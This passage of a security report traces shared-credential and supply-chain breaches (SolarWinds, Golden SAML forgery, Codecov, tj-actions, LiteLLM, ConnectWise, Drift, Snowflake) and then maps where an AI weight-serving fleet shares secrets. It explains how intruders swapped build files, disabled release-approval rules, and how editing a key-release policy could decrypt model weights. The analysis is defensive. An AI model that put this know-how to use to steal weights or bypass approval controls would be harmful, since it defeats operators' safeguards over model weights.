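| Customers using Orion | About 33,000 | Krebs on Security, from the company's filing |
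| Customers who downloaded an altered version | Up to 18,000 | SolarWinds |
| Customers hacked through SUNBURST | Fewer than 100 | SolarWinds |
| Companies compromised | About 100 | White House |
| Federal agencies compromised | 9 | White House |
| First access to discovery | January 2019 to late 2020, almost two years | GAO and SolarWinds |

The two counts of victims differ slightly, since nine agencies and about 100 companies make more than 100 organisations. This is probably because they counted different things, although SolarWinds also had an obvious interest in a low figure. The company counted customers hacked through its own product, but the same intruders also got in by other means. CISA was investigating victims who did not use Orion, or whose copy showed no sign of exploitation, and found that in some cases the intruders had guessed passwords or used badly protected administrator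 accounts.

On either count, the intruders pursued fewer than one in a hundred of the organisations that had downloaded an altered update. They could have reached fewer than 18,000 organisations, because some servers were never updated or had no internet connection, but nobody has published a reliable figure. The count of victims is probably also incomplete. GAO found that agencies had preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. Neuberger said that many of the companies were technology firms whose own products could be used to launch further intrusions. An Orion customer list would not include those firms' customers.

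CISA divided networks into those that had never had the altered file, those that had it but showed no signs of further activity, and those that showed signs that the intruders had gone further. Organisations in the second group still had to confirm by forensic analysis that nothing more had happened, rebuild the Orion server, and change every password and shared secret it had used. CISA told those in the third group to assume that the intruders had compromised the whole environment, which some might have to rebuild.

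### Golden SAML: forging one organisation's logins

The intruders mainly wanted email and documents from their chosen victims, and many organisations kept these in Microsoft's cloud. A large organisation often runs an identity provider on its own premises and configures the cloud to accept tokens that the provider signs. These tokens commonly use the Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML), a standard format for signed login statements. The signing key is then on a server inside the organisation's network, where an intruder with enough privileges can copy it.

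Microsoft's *Customer Guidance on Recent Nation-State Cyber Attacks* (2020) lists the malicious code in Orion first among the intruders' techniques, but cautions that not every attack used all of them. The code gave the intruders a foothold, from which they obtained administrator credentials. With administrator permissions, they could reach the organisation's token-signing certificate and its private key, then forge a token for any of its users and present it to the cloud. Mandiant, FireEye's incident-response business, observed the group doing this.

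Reiner (2017) had described the method three years earlier in *Golden SAML*, written for the security company CyberArk, and had released a tool that carried it out. Reiner named it after the "golden ticket", an earlier way of forging logins inside a Windows network, and noted that a forger can make the tokens on any computer and that they keep working after the user changes their password.

Reiner did not consider this a vulnerability in SAML or in any product, because the attacker must first take over the server that holds the key. The US National Security Agency's advisory *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) took the same view, stating that the security of the cloud accounts depends on the organisation's own login servers. This is correct, but it can understate the theft's seriousness. An organisation that found the intruders and cleaned every machine on its premises would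 still be exposed to them in the cloud until it replaced the signing key. Even replacing the key might not be enough, because CISA saw the intruders add their own credentials to applications in victims' cloud accounts, and Microsoft reported that they had registered additional identity providers for the cloud to trust.

The mathematics is the same as in the Microsoft case, but each stolen key gave access to far less. Storm-0558's one consumer key could have given access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox, while each key the SolarWinds intruders stole worked only for one organisation's services. To forge logins at 50 organisations, they would have needed 50 keys, each from a separately defended network where they might have been caught.

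But those 50 thefts would not have been independent of one another. Separate keys limited the damage from losing any one of them, but the altered updates weakened the protection around all of them in the same few months by placing a backdoor on a privileged server in each network. The intruders still had to do the rest of the work for each victim. That and their wish to stay hidden are the most plausible reasons they stopped at about 100.

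Separate keys also gave the victims a way to detect forged tokens. In 2023 only Microsoft could compare the tokens in use with those its systems had issued, but an organisation with its own identity provider has its own record of issued tokens. CISA recommended looking for cloud logins with no matching entry in that record, tokens valid for much longer than the usual hour, and tokens first used at the moment they were issued, since a real user takes a few seconds. The cloud logs were less dependable, because not every Microsoft licence included logging of this kind of access to mail.

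### How FireEye found it

FireEye, one of the victims, found the intrusion, which SolarWinds and the government had missed. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) dates FireEye's detection of an intruder in its own systems to November 2020. Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, later said in interviews that security staff had noticed an employee with two phones registered to receive login codes. They called the employee, who had registered only one. FireEye's investigators traced that login back to the Orion server and reverse-engineered its software. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, and FireEye published its findings the next day.

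SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* describes two customer requests for help, made before the attack was discovered, that the company later thought might be related to it. SolarWinds investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause. By the time of the second, in November 2020, SolarWinds was looking at clean builds, because the intruders had removed their code from its systems in June.

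FireEye disclosed the compromise almost nine months after the build was signed on 24 March. The State Department took about a month to detect its intruders in 2023. In both cases a customer noticed the intruders by their behaviour after they had got in. FireEye sold intrusion detection, so its success is weak evidence of how soon an ordinary customer would have noticed.

### What build records and repeated builds would have caught

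Since the signature covered only the finished file, an obvious remedy is to sign a record of how the file was built, called provenance. The build system normally writes and signs this record, which identifies the source code version, the build system itself, the instructions it followed and the hash of the resulting file. A customer can then refuse any file that the official build system did not build from the official source.

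The best-known framework for this is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google published in 2021 and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains. It grades how far a customer can rely on a provenance record. Build level 1 requires only that the record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key inaccessible to the build's own instructions.

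A provenance record for an altered Orion update would probably have shown nothing wrong. It would have correctly listed SolarWinds' repository, the source version, the official build server and the update's hash, because the server did fetch clean source and SUNSPOT swapped a source file afterwards. The record could not have been relied on to reveal the swap, because the intruders controlled the system that would have written it.

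Level 3 would have made the attack harder. SUNSPOT relied on a server that stayed in service between builds, where a scheduled task could restart the malware. If each build had run on a fresh machine that the service deleted afterwards, the intruders would have had to alter the template for those machines or the software that managed them, which they might have been able to do after nine months of study. If the compiler had logged a hash of each source file as it read it, and someone had compared the hashes with the repository, that more detailed record could have exposed the swap directly.

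Independent rebuilding does not rely on the first build system's own records. Someone compiles the same source on a separate system and compares the two files. SolarWinds' repository was clean, so any build system without SUNSPOT would have produced a different file, and the comparison would have exposed the intrusion as early as the attackers' test run in October 2019. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces exactly the same file. Many builds fail this requirement for harmless reasons, such as the compiler writing the current time into the program. Developers have to remove these differences first so that they don't hide one caused by tampering.

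After the attack, SolarWinds began building its software in three environments with separate credentials and comparing the results, so an intruder would now have to repeat the attack in all three. Customers cannot check the comparison themselves because they do not have Orion's source code. An operator that builds its own software image for a fleet of model servers has the source, so it can run a second build itself and compare the two.

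Repeated builds would not catch a malicious change to the source code, because every environment would compile it. They also would not catch tampering with a compiler or library that all the environments share.

| Attack | Publisher's signature | Signed provenance | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the file after release | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A thief signs a different program with the publisher's stolen key | Missed | Caught, if customers insist on a record from the official build system | Caught |
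| Malware swaps a source file on the build server, as at SolarWinds | Missed | Missed, if the malware controls the build system | Caught, if one build system is clean |
| Someone slips malicious code into the repository | Missed | Missed, although the record helps trace the change later | Missed |

The SolarWinds intruders had access to the development environment and might have tried the repository instead, but that would have been riskier because a repository keeps a history of changes that other developers can read.

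### Where these practices stand

Provenance spread faster than rebuilding, mainly because large software-hosting services can generate the records automatically. npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, began accepting provenance records in 2023, and PyPI, its Python counterpart, began accepting signed attestations in late 2024. Both made them optional for publishers, and in 2025 the standard installation tools still accepted packages without them, so an attacker could leave them out. Version 1.0 of SLSA, released in 2023, dropped the requirement for reproducible builds that the first draft had included at its highest level. A revision in late 2025 added separate levels for the control of source code, which address the last row of the table.

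Reproducible builds are most common in open-source software, where anyone can get the source code and repeat the build. Volunteers for Debian, a free operating system, have worked on this for more than a decade and can reproduce well over 90% of its packages in the project's own tests. Commercial software like Orion is harder to check this way because outsiders cannot rebuild it.

After the SolarWinds attack, the US government tried to use its purchasing power to improve software security. An executive order of May 2021 led to a rule that suppliers of software to federal agencies sign a form stating that they followed secure development practices, including keeping provenance data. They did not have to submit records to support the statement. An executive order in June 2025 ended a plan to collect those records, and in January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement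 for the form and left each agency to decide what to ask of its suppliers.

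## Credentials collected from shared tools and vendors: Codecov and later cases

The SolarWinds intruders had to work their way from the Orion server to each victim's passwords and keys. An intruder who tampers with a tool in a build pipeline can skip that work, because the pipeline already holds the secrets it needs to fetch private source code, publish releases and install them on servers. Developers often supply these secrets as environment variables, named values that every program in the same job can read. A tool that only measures test coverage may therefore be able to read the key that signs the company's releases.

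Vendors can also hold secrets that work inside their customers' systems. A backup service, for example, needs permission to read every mailbox it copies. A thief who steals the vendor's secret can use it without running any code on the customer's systems.

### How one line got into Codecov's script

Codecov's customers ran a short script, the Bash Uploader, at the end of their automated tests to send the results to Codecov. Their pipelines downloaded the script from Codecov's website and ran it immediately. Three add-ons for popular build services also contained the script, so some customers may have run it without knowing its name. The security company Arete put Codecov's clients at about 29,000, including IBM, Mozilla and Royal Bank of Canada.

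Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) and Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) together give this sequence.

1. Codecov published a Docker image, a packaged copy of its software for customers who wanted to run it on their own machines. Docker assembles an image in layers, and a file that a later step deletes can remain readable in an earlier layer.
2. In one of these layers the intruder found a key to a Google Cloud Storage account, which gave write access to the place where Codecov kept the Bash Uploader.
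3. The intruder added one line to the stored script. It collected all the environment variables and the addresses of the customer's code repositories, and sent them to an outside server. It gave up after half a second and suppressed errors, so the customer's build carried on as usual.
4. Pipelines that fetched the script while the line was there ran it along with the rest.

The key had leaked from the image made for customers who ran Codecov on their own machines, but those customers were very unlikely to be affected because their pipelines normally fetched the script from their own installation.

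Codecov counted 108 separate periods between 31 January and 1 April 2021 in which the script contained the extra line. Between those periods, the intruder may have removed the line to avoid notice, or Codecov's own updates may have overwritten it.

A customer noticed the tampering on 1 April after computing the hash of the downloaded script and finding that it differed from the one Codecov published on GitHub, where it kept its source code. The comparison worked because the intruder could change the script in Google's storage but had not changed the hash on GitHub. If Codecov had kept the hash next to the script, the same key might have let the intruder replace both.

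Codecov admitted that it had not properly documented how to make this check. Nobody reported a mismatch for 60 days, so probably very few customers were comparing hashes. A signature would have been a better safeguard, since the intruder changed the file after release and did not have a signing key. Codecov later replaced the script with a program that it planned to sign.

### What customers lost, and what that opened

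Codecov removed the line the day it learned of it but did not tell customers until two weeks later, on 15 April, explaining that it had needed the time to gather accurate information. Removing the line did not protect the credentials already taken, and their owners did not yet know they had to replace them.

Twilio, which sells communication services to software developers, replaced its exposed credentials after Codecov's notice. On 22 April GitHub told Twilio that someone had used an exposed token to clone some of its code repositories before that notice. Twilio searched the copied code, found a small number of customers' email addresses, and replaced every secret in the repositories that the intruder might have copied. It did not say when the copying happened, so it is unclear whether a warning on 1 April would have prevented it.

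The Codecov breach exposed a more dangerous credential at HashiCorp, a private key for signing releases. The company makes tools for running cloud systems, including Terraform, which sets up servers from written instructions. A few of its pipelines ran the Codecov script, and the key was in one of their environment variables. According to HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021), the key signed the lists of hashes that customers use to check the company's downloads.

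A thief could have used that key to sign a list of hashes for malicious files, and the files would then have passed a customer's check. The thief would also have had to get the files to customers, by breaking into HashiCorp's download site or luring people to a copy of it. HashiCorp found no sign that anyone had tried. The leak did not affect the separate keys it used to sign its Windows, Mac and Linux packages.

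Replacing the signing key took longer than replacing a login key, which an operator can remove from a central list. HashiCorp revoked the old key and re-signed most of its releases within a week of Codecov's notice. But Terraform automatically checks its plugins against the key, so HashiCorp also had to publish new versions of Terraform, which it did on 26 April. Customers who did not upgrade presumably continued to trust the stolen key.

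One stolen secret can expose others. A script that measured test coverage exposed HashiCorp's signing key, which could have given attackers access to its customers' systems. Codecov could not have listed everything at risk in advance, because it did not know what its customers kept in their environment variables. Cybersecurity Help's *HashiCorp discloses security incident following Codecov supply-chain attack* repeats an earlier report that the intruders had gained restricted access to hundreds of customers' networks. Few of those customers have identified themselves. Rapid7, a security company, said someone had accessed a small part of its source code, and the Japanese online marketplace Mercari said customer records had leaked.

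HashiCorp replaced more signing keys two years later, when the build service CircleCI told customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2023-01* (2023) lists these keys, which the company replaced as a precaution although it had found no unauthorised access. It planned to introduce a new key for its Linux packages in January and revoke the old one in April, so customers' systems would have accepted both for three months.

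### tj-actions: 23,000 projects, 218 leaks

In March 2025 an intruder altered tj-actions/changed-files, a small free tool that lists which files a developer has changed. More than 23,000 GitHub repositories used it in their pipelines. Most referred to it by a version label, which a tool's owner can move from one piece of code to another. The intruder moved almost all the labels to a single malicious version, so even projects that had deliberately stayed on an old release ran the malicious code.

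The code searched the build machine's memory for secrets and printed them in the build log, but did not send them anywhere. Anyone, including the intruder, could read the secrets in a public project's log, while the logs of private projects exposed them only to people who already had access.

The security company Endor Labs followed 5,416 repositories that referred to the tool. Of these, 614 ran it while it was malicious, and 218 of those (about 4 per cent of the 5,416) printed secrets. Most of the leaked secrets were tokens that GitHub issues for a single job and cancels when the job ends, but some projects also exposed longer-lasting credentials for Amazon's cloud, npm and other services.

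The number was small partly because of luck, since most projects did not run the tool in the day or so before GitHub took it down. The tokens were also short-lived by design, so many tj-actions users had nothing left to replace by the time they read the news, whereas Codecov's customers had to replace long-lived keys by hand. Projects that referred to the tool by the hash of a particular version, which nobody can redirect to different code, were also mostly safe.

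Researchers at Palo Alto Networks traced the intrusion back through other projects. The intruders had stolen a token from a developer of SpotBugs, a tool for finding programming errors, and used it to get into reviewdog, which automates code review. They then altered reviewdog's code to obtain the credentials for tj-actions. Their first target appears to have been the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and they altered tj-actions for all its users only after that attempt failed.

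StepSecurity, a company that monitors build pipelines, noticed on the first day that pipelines were contacting an internet address they had not contacted before. Unusual behaviour had also revealed the intruders at the State Department in 2023.

### LiteLLM: a key that nobody revoked

The recent case closest to AI serving, on 21 October 2026, involved LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies place between their own applications and AI models. Applications send every request to the gateway, which forwards it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a model the company runs itself, and tracks spending. To do this, it stores the company's keys for all these providers in one database.

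*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes how intruders got the project's own release system to publish malware. On 27 May a team member accidentally committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI coding agents. The team noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

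The key worked for another four and a half months. On 10 October an intruder used it to enter the agent platform, which held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, when it should have belonged to a special account with few permissions. GitHub also treated it as having already passed the second login check. The intruder could now change any of the project's repositories.

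The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the intruder used jobs in two internal repositories that same evening to send out two engineers' tokens, then deleted the job records within minutes. The intruder also searched LiteLLM's other systems for credentials, mainly keys for using AI models.

Eleven days later the intruder tried to make the release system take its code from a lookalike repository named "Berri-AI" instead of the real "BerriAI". An approval rule blocked the change, so the intruder used the owner's token to switch the rule off. Releases normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, to publish fixes faster, the team had started letting any engineer approve a release that another had started. The intruder had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the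 release and the other to approve it.

Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the device rule anyway, and they think the intruder used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention. The relaxed rule therefore probably did more to keep the release from being noticed than to make it possible. The missed revocation in May and the decision to give an experimental platform the owner's token mattered far more.

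### What the LiteLLM malware took

LiteLLM's release system built and signed the malicious version, as SolarWinds' had done. Here, though, the source code was wrong from the start, and a provenance record naming the source repository could have exposed the extra hyphen to a customer who checked the name exactly. LiteLLM (2026) replaced its image-signing key on 23 October, and by 15 November it had switched to "keyless" signing, in which the release system obtains a short-lived certificate for each release and stores no permanent key that a thief could copy and use later. Keyless signing would not have stopped the October release, because the intruder controlled the system that does the signing.

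The malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. According to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), it gathered login keys for other servers, cloud and pipeline credentials, passwords saved in browsers, and the AI providers' keys in the gateway's database. On cloud servers it also requested the credentials of the machine's role, the identity the server uses to access other cloud services. It sent all of this to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

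A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack 27 minutes after the release appeared on PyPI. PyPI blocked the version at 13:23 UTC, an hour and three quarters after its release. Infected Docker images stayed up for about an hour longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the account that hosted them. The images carried labels such as "latest", so anyone who requested the newest copy received an infected one.

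Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so the number of affected organisations is probably much smaller. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the intruder was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz recognised this as a known crime in which thieves run AI services on other people's accounts at the owners' expense. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

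A stolen provider key lets a thief send requests to a model but not copy its weights. The gateway server's cloud role is more worrying for a company that runs its own models. If that role could read the storage that held the company's weights, the malware would have collected a credential that gave access to them. Nobody has reported that this happened, and the thieves were evidently more interested in computing time than in weights.

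Criminals had already compromised LiteLLM in March 2026. G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) attributes that attack to the group TeamPCP, which got in through updates to an automated security scanner. LiteLLM (2026) suspected at the time that the intruders had used credentials stolen through Trivy, a popular scanner. The infected packages were online for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM then tightened its release process, but the October intruder got around the new controls with an administrator's token that could turn them off.

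### ConnectWise: one credential, accepted by every customer

In the cases described so far, the intruder's code ran on the customers' machines. In October 2026, intruders got into the Microsoft 365 tenants of ConnectWise's customers without running code there, because those tenants already accepted ConnectWise's credential.

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, which run computer systems for smaller businesses. Its Cloud Backup service, formerly SkyKick, copies customers' email, files and chats. After a single approval from a customer's administrator, the backup application could sign in to that customer's tenant by itself, using a credential that ConnectWise kept in its own tenant. According to IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026), customers could not have caused or prevented the credential's theft.

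On 15 October someone used that credential to request tokens in one customer tenant after another. The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential* (2026) reports that, according to the security company Huntress, the intruder went through the tenants in order of their identification numbers, a few seconds apart, which suggests a script working through a list. Microsoft's identity provider issued genuine tokens because the requests used the backup application's credential, so a search for forgeries, like the one in 2023, would have found nothing. But the requests came from a commercial hosting company's address, whereas the real service used private addresses inside Microsoft's cloud.

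The second login factor did not help either. In *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* (Palmer, 2026), Justin Kohler of the security company SpecterOps explains that an application signs in without a user or a phone, so there is nobody to ask for a code. The intruder received all the application's permissions, which were broad because a backup service has to read everything to copy it and needs write access to restore it.

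Estimates of the number of tenants differ widely because they measure different things.

| Tenants | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 162 | Confirmed sign-ins by the evening of 16 October | Huntress, in IntelFusions |
| 173 | Confirmed sign-ins, updated by 17 October | Huntress, in The Hacker News |
| More than 2,250 | Tenants where the intruder attempted to sign in | Microsoft, in EconoTimes |
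| Nearly 1,000 | Tenants reached, as reported in November | Security Buzz |

Huntress could confirm only sign-ins it had records of, so its count is a minimum. Microsoft's figure of 2,250 counts attempts, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026), so it is closer to a measure of reach. The later figure, from Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026), falls between the two and is perhaps the best available guide. Haranas (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack*, counts the affected partner companies in the thousands, including those that only lost the service while ConnectWise investigated.

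Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes the group's use of ARTEX, an AI system for testing and breaking into networks. Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026) quotes a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, enough to try each of the 2,250 tenants once in less than a minute. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* is more cautious about the AI's role and reports that Huntress' own records are consistent with a person directing scripts.

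An ordinary script can sign in to a list of tenants, so that step hardly required AI. AI would help more afterwards, in deciding what to take from each tenant and how to keep access. The SolarWinds intruders did that work by hand and stopped at about 100 victims. If software can now do it, future intruders may exploit far more of the tenants that a stolen secret opens, and defenders should rely less on intruders having limited time.

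In at least one tenant, the intruder also used a separate ConnectWise application to give that application the Global Administrator role, then ran a script that added new secrets to two other trusted applications, a management tool for service providers and Huntress's own security product. Service providers' tools often have access to many of their customers' tenants, so one added secret could give access to several more tenants. Disabling the backup application would not have removed this access.

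ConnectWise began investigating on 15 October, the day of the mass sign-ins, and shut off Cloud Backup and two related services over the next few days. It had found no evidence that anyone had taken the backup data. Customers could protect themselves sooner by disabling the application in their own tenants, although tokens already issued kept working for up to 90 minutes. Customers who did this went without Cloud Backup until ConnectWise could restore the service.

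### Separate keys in one cabinet: Drift and easyDNS

A vendor that holds a separate credential for each customer can still expose them all at once if it keeps them in the same place. Drift, a website chat tool owned by the sales software company Salesloft, worked this way. Many of its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their own customer records. Salesforce had issued a separate token for each connection, and Drift stored these tokens.

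Mandiant found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the stored tokens. Between 8 and 18 August the intruder used them to export data from Salesforce. Google's analysts estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations, including the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce on 20 August.

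The intruder then searched the exported records for more secrets, because customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support messages. Cloudflare searched its own stolen records and found 104 of its tokens. It had seen no suspicious use of them, but it replaced them. Google found that the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read a few Google Workspace mailboxes, and it advised customers to treat every credential connected to Drift as stolen.

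Okta, which sells identity systems, was also a Drift customer, and the intruder tried to use Okta's token. Drift's bearer tokens would normally work for anyone who held them, but the attempt failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept that connection only from approved internet addresses. The intruder in the ConnectWise case also connected from an unusual address, so the same kind of restriction might have stopped those sign-ins if customers had applied it to the backup application in their tenants.

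easyDNS, a Canadian company that registers internet domain names, had a smaller store. Some customers had pasted keys to their Amazon accounts into its control panel so that easyDNS could update their address records there. The Hacker News' *easyDNS Breach Exposes Customer AWS Keys and Mail Password Hashes* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 the company found an unauthorised login to its own Amazon account, on the same morning that customers reported misuse of their keys.

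Each easyDNS customer's exposure depended on the permissions they had chosen. A key with administrator rights exposed the whole account, while a key limited to address records exposed only those records, though a thief could still use it to redirect the customer's web traffic. ConnectWise's customers had less choice, because the backup service could not have worked with narrow permissions.

### Snowflake: many victims without a shared secret

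Mass thefts do not always need a shared secret. In 2024, thieves copied data from companies' accounts on Snowflake, a cloud service for storing and analysing large databases. Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected. The thieves took records from Ticketmaster and the bank Santander, as well as call and text records covering nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers.

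Mandiant traced every Snowflake incident it handled to a customer's own password and found no evidence that anyone had broken into Snowflake itself, although the incidents at first resembled the theft of a master key. Malware on employees' and contractors' computers had collected the passwords over several years, some as early as 2020, and criminals had been trading them. The affected accounts had no second login factor, and many of the passwords had never been changed.

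The attackers had collected separate credentials for 165 Snowflake customers, not one credential that worked for all of them. Snowflake had more than 9,000 customers, and those whose passwords had not leaked, or who required a code from a phone, were safe. Any of the victims could have protected itself, whereas a ConnectWise customer could only have limited what the backup service's credential could do.

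The thefts were not fully independent either. Snowflake left the second factor optional, so every account whose owner had not turned it on had the same weakness, and a thief who learned to exploit one could try the rest with little extra effort. Snowflake has since begun requiring the second factor for people who log in with a password. This one policy change protects many customers at once because they share a provider, which is also why a single stolen key can expose many of them.

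### How long the thefts lasted, and who noticed

Recent intrusions came to light in hours or days instead of months, partly because their last steps were conspicuous. The tj-actions intruder printed secrets in public logs, the LiteLLM intruder published malware in a library that several security companies watch, and the ConnectWise intruder signed in to many tenants in a few hours. Quieter stages went unnoticed for longer, including the 11 days that the LiteLLM intruder had the owner's token and the months before anyone used Drift's tokens.

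Customers and outside researchers reported the theft in most of the cases whose discovery is well documented. They saw the stolen secret in use, while the affected company often had no sign of the theft. The list includes only discovered thefts, so the times below probably understate how long a careful intruder can stay hidden. The times run from the first known misuse unless the table gives another starting point.

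| Case | Shared element | Reach | Known use | Time to detection | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Altered software update | Up to 18,000 customers downloaded it | About 100 companies and 9 US agencies | Almost 9 months after the altered build | FireEye, a customer |
| Codecov, 2021 | Script in customers' build pipelines | At most about 29,000 clients | Reportedly hundreds of networks | 60 days | A customer |
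| Microsoft, 2023 | Signing key | Essentially any Exchange Online mailbox | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | About a month | US State Department, a customer |
| Snowflake, 2024 | None; separately stolen passwords | Accounts with a leaked password and no second factor | About 165 organisations notified | About 5 weeks to recognise the campaign | Mandiant |
| tj-actions, 2025 | Step in build pipelines | More than 23,000 repositories | 218 repositories found to have leaked secrets | Same day | StepSecurity |
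| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Store of customers' tokens | Every system connected to Drift | More than 700 organisations potentially affected | 12 days until the tokens were cancelled | First alarm unclear |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Release pipeline | About 49,000 downloads | Tests of stolen cloud credentials; no victim named by 26 October | 27 minutes after release; 11 days after the intruder's entry | A researcher at Upwind |
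| ConnectWise, 2026 | Backup application's credential | Every tenant with the application installed | 173 tenants confirmed early; later nearly 1,000 | Same day as the mass sign-ins | ConnectWise and Huntress; first alarm unclear |
| easyDNS, 2026 | Store of customers' Amazon keys | Whatever each key allowed | Several customers reported misuse | Unknown, because the start is unknown | The company and its customers, the same morning |

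## Where a weight-serving fleet shares its secrets

An operator that serves an AI model from many data centres uses the same kinds of shared secrets as the companies in the earlier cases, but its secrets all protect copies of one file, the model's weights. Following the weights from storage to the chips that run the model helps locate those secrets.

### From encrypted file to running model

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* sets out a reference design for serving a model on machines whose operator is not meant to see the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a similar design in more detail. Pattern Labs is an AI security company, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. Both designs use confidential computing, in which the hardware sets aside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. The weights take roughly this path:

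1. The model's owner encrypts the weights with a data key and puts the encrypted file in cloud storage. The owner usually encrypts the data key too, with a second key that stays inside a key-release service.
2. A new server starts from a server image, a packaged copy of its operating system and the program that runs the model. The server uses its storage role, a cloud identity with permission to read the file, to fetch the encrypted weights.
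3. The server's hardware computes hashes of the image and signs them, which produces an attestation. The attestation also carries a new public key that the server has just generated.
4. The key-release service compares the hashes with its list of approved images. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the server's new public key, and sends it back.
5. The server decrypts the weights inside the protected area and loads them into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the model's arithmetic.

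The weights have to be readable at step 5 because the chips calculate with them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider existing methods for computing on encrypted numbers too immature for models of this size. According to *CloakLM*, even Nvidia chips with confidential computing switched on only restrict who may read the accelerator's memory and leave its contents unencrypted.

In this design no employee needs to know the key. Anyone the key-release service's policy authorises can have the weights decrypted, so an intruder who can change that policy doesn't need to steal a key.

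### What every server depends on

| Stage | What the fleet shares | What an intruder could do with it | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file in storage | The storage role | Copy the file, which is unreadable without the key | ConnectWise: one credential that many tenants accepted |
| Decryption key | The data key, if every copy of the file uses the same one | Decrypt any copy of the file | Microsoft: one signing key for all consumer accounts |
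| Key-release service | Its policy, and the administrators who can edit it | Approve a machine of their own and receive the key | LiteLLM: an owner's token that could switch off approval rules |
| Attested server | The server image, and the pipeline that builds and signs it | Run their own code next to the decrypted weights | SolarWinds: an altered build with a genuine signature |
| Readable weights in memory | The cluster administrator's identity | Start programs on any server, and read the weights where no hardware protects them | SolarWinds: stolen administrator credentials inside victims' networks |

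The administrators of the key-release service hold the most dangerous of these shared powers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example in which an intruder takes over the administrator account of a model owner that uses Amazon's cloud. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, gains permission to use it through "a simple policy edit", and decrypts the weights. The protected hardware on the servers that run the model does not prevent the theft, because the intruder never accesses those servers.

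NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* claims protection against a host administrator who reads a server's memory and an attacker who copies unencrypted weights from a disk. It excludes a compromised attestation or key-release administrator, a malicious image from the model's owner, and flaws in the program that runs the model. It also excludes physical attacks and side channels, which leak information through a chip's timing or power use.

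In NVIDIA's design, the model's owner sets the conditions for release, a platform operator runs the machines without access to the weights, and a key-release authority enforces the conditions without control of the machines. This works best when the parties are separate organisations. A company that serves its own model may fill all these roles itself, and its administrators may all log in through one identity provider. An intruder who stole that provider's signing key, as the SolarWinds intruders did at some victims, could pose as any administrator.

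The owner can reduce this dependency by running the key-release service on their own machine outside the cloud, where a stolen cloud administrator account cannot edit its policy. The owner then has to build the service securely and check attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as hard engineering with its own pitfalls. Another option is to run the service inside the protected area, so that the key never leaves it. RAND's strictest security levels for weights in effect require this, but it is awkward on some current systems because the protected area has no permanent storage for a key.

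An attestation shows which image a server is running but not whether the image is harmless, just as SolarWinds' signature showed only who had signed the update. If intruders altered the image during the build and the operator then put the finished image's hash on the approved list, every server would report its image accurately and the key-release service would send each one the key. Intruders who could forge attestations could get the key without altering the image.

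Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" for this reason, and recommend reproducible builds, which would have exposed the swapped file at SolarWinds. They also advise keeping outside software in the image to a minimum, because each library brings its own supply chain. The program that loads the weights need not be specific to one model, so an operator can use the same image for several. That leaves less code to check, but one tampered image could then expose all of the models.

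Replacing a flawed image does not protect the key if the old image's hash stays on the approved list, because an intruder can start the old image, exploit the flaw and receive the key. Microsoft made a similar mistake when it stopped signing with its 2016 key but kept accepting signatures made with it.

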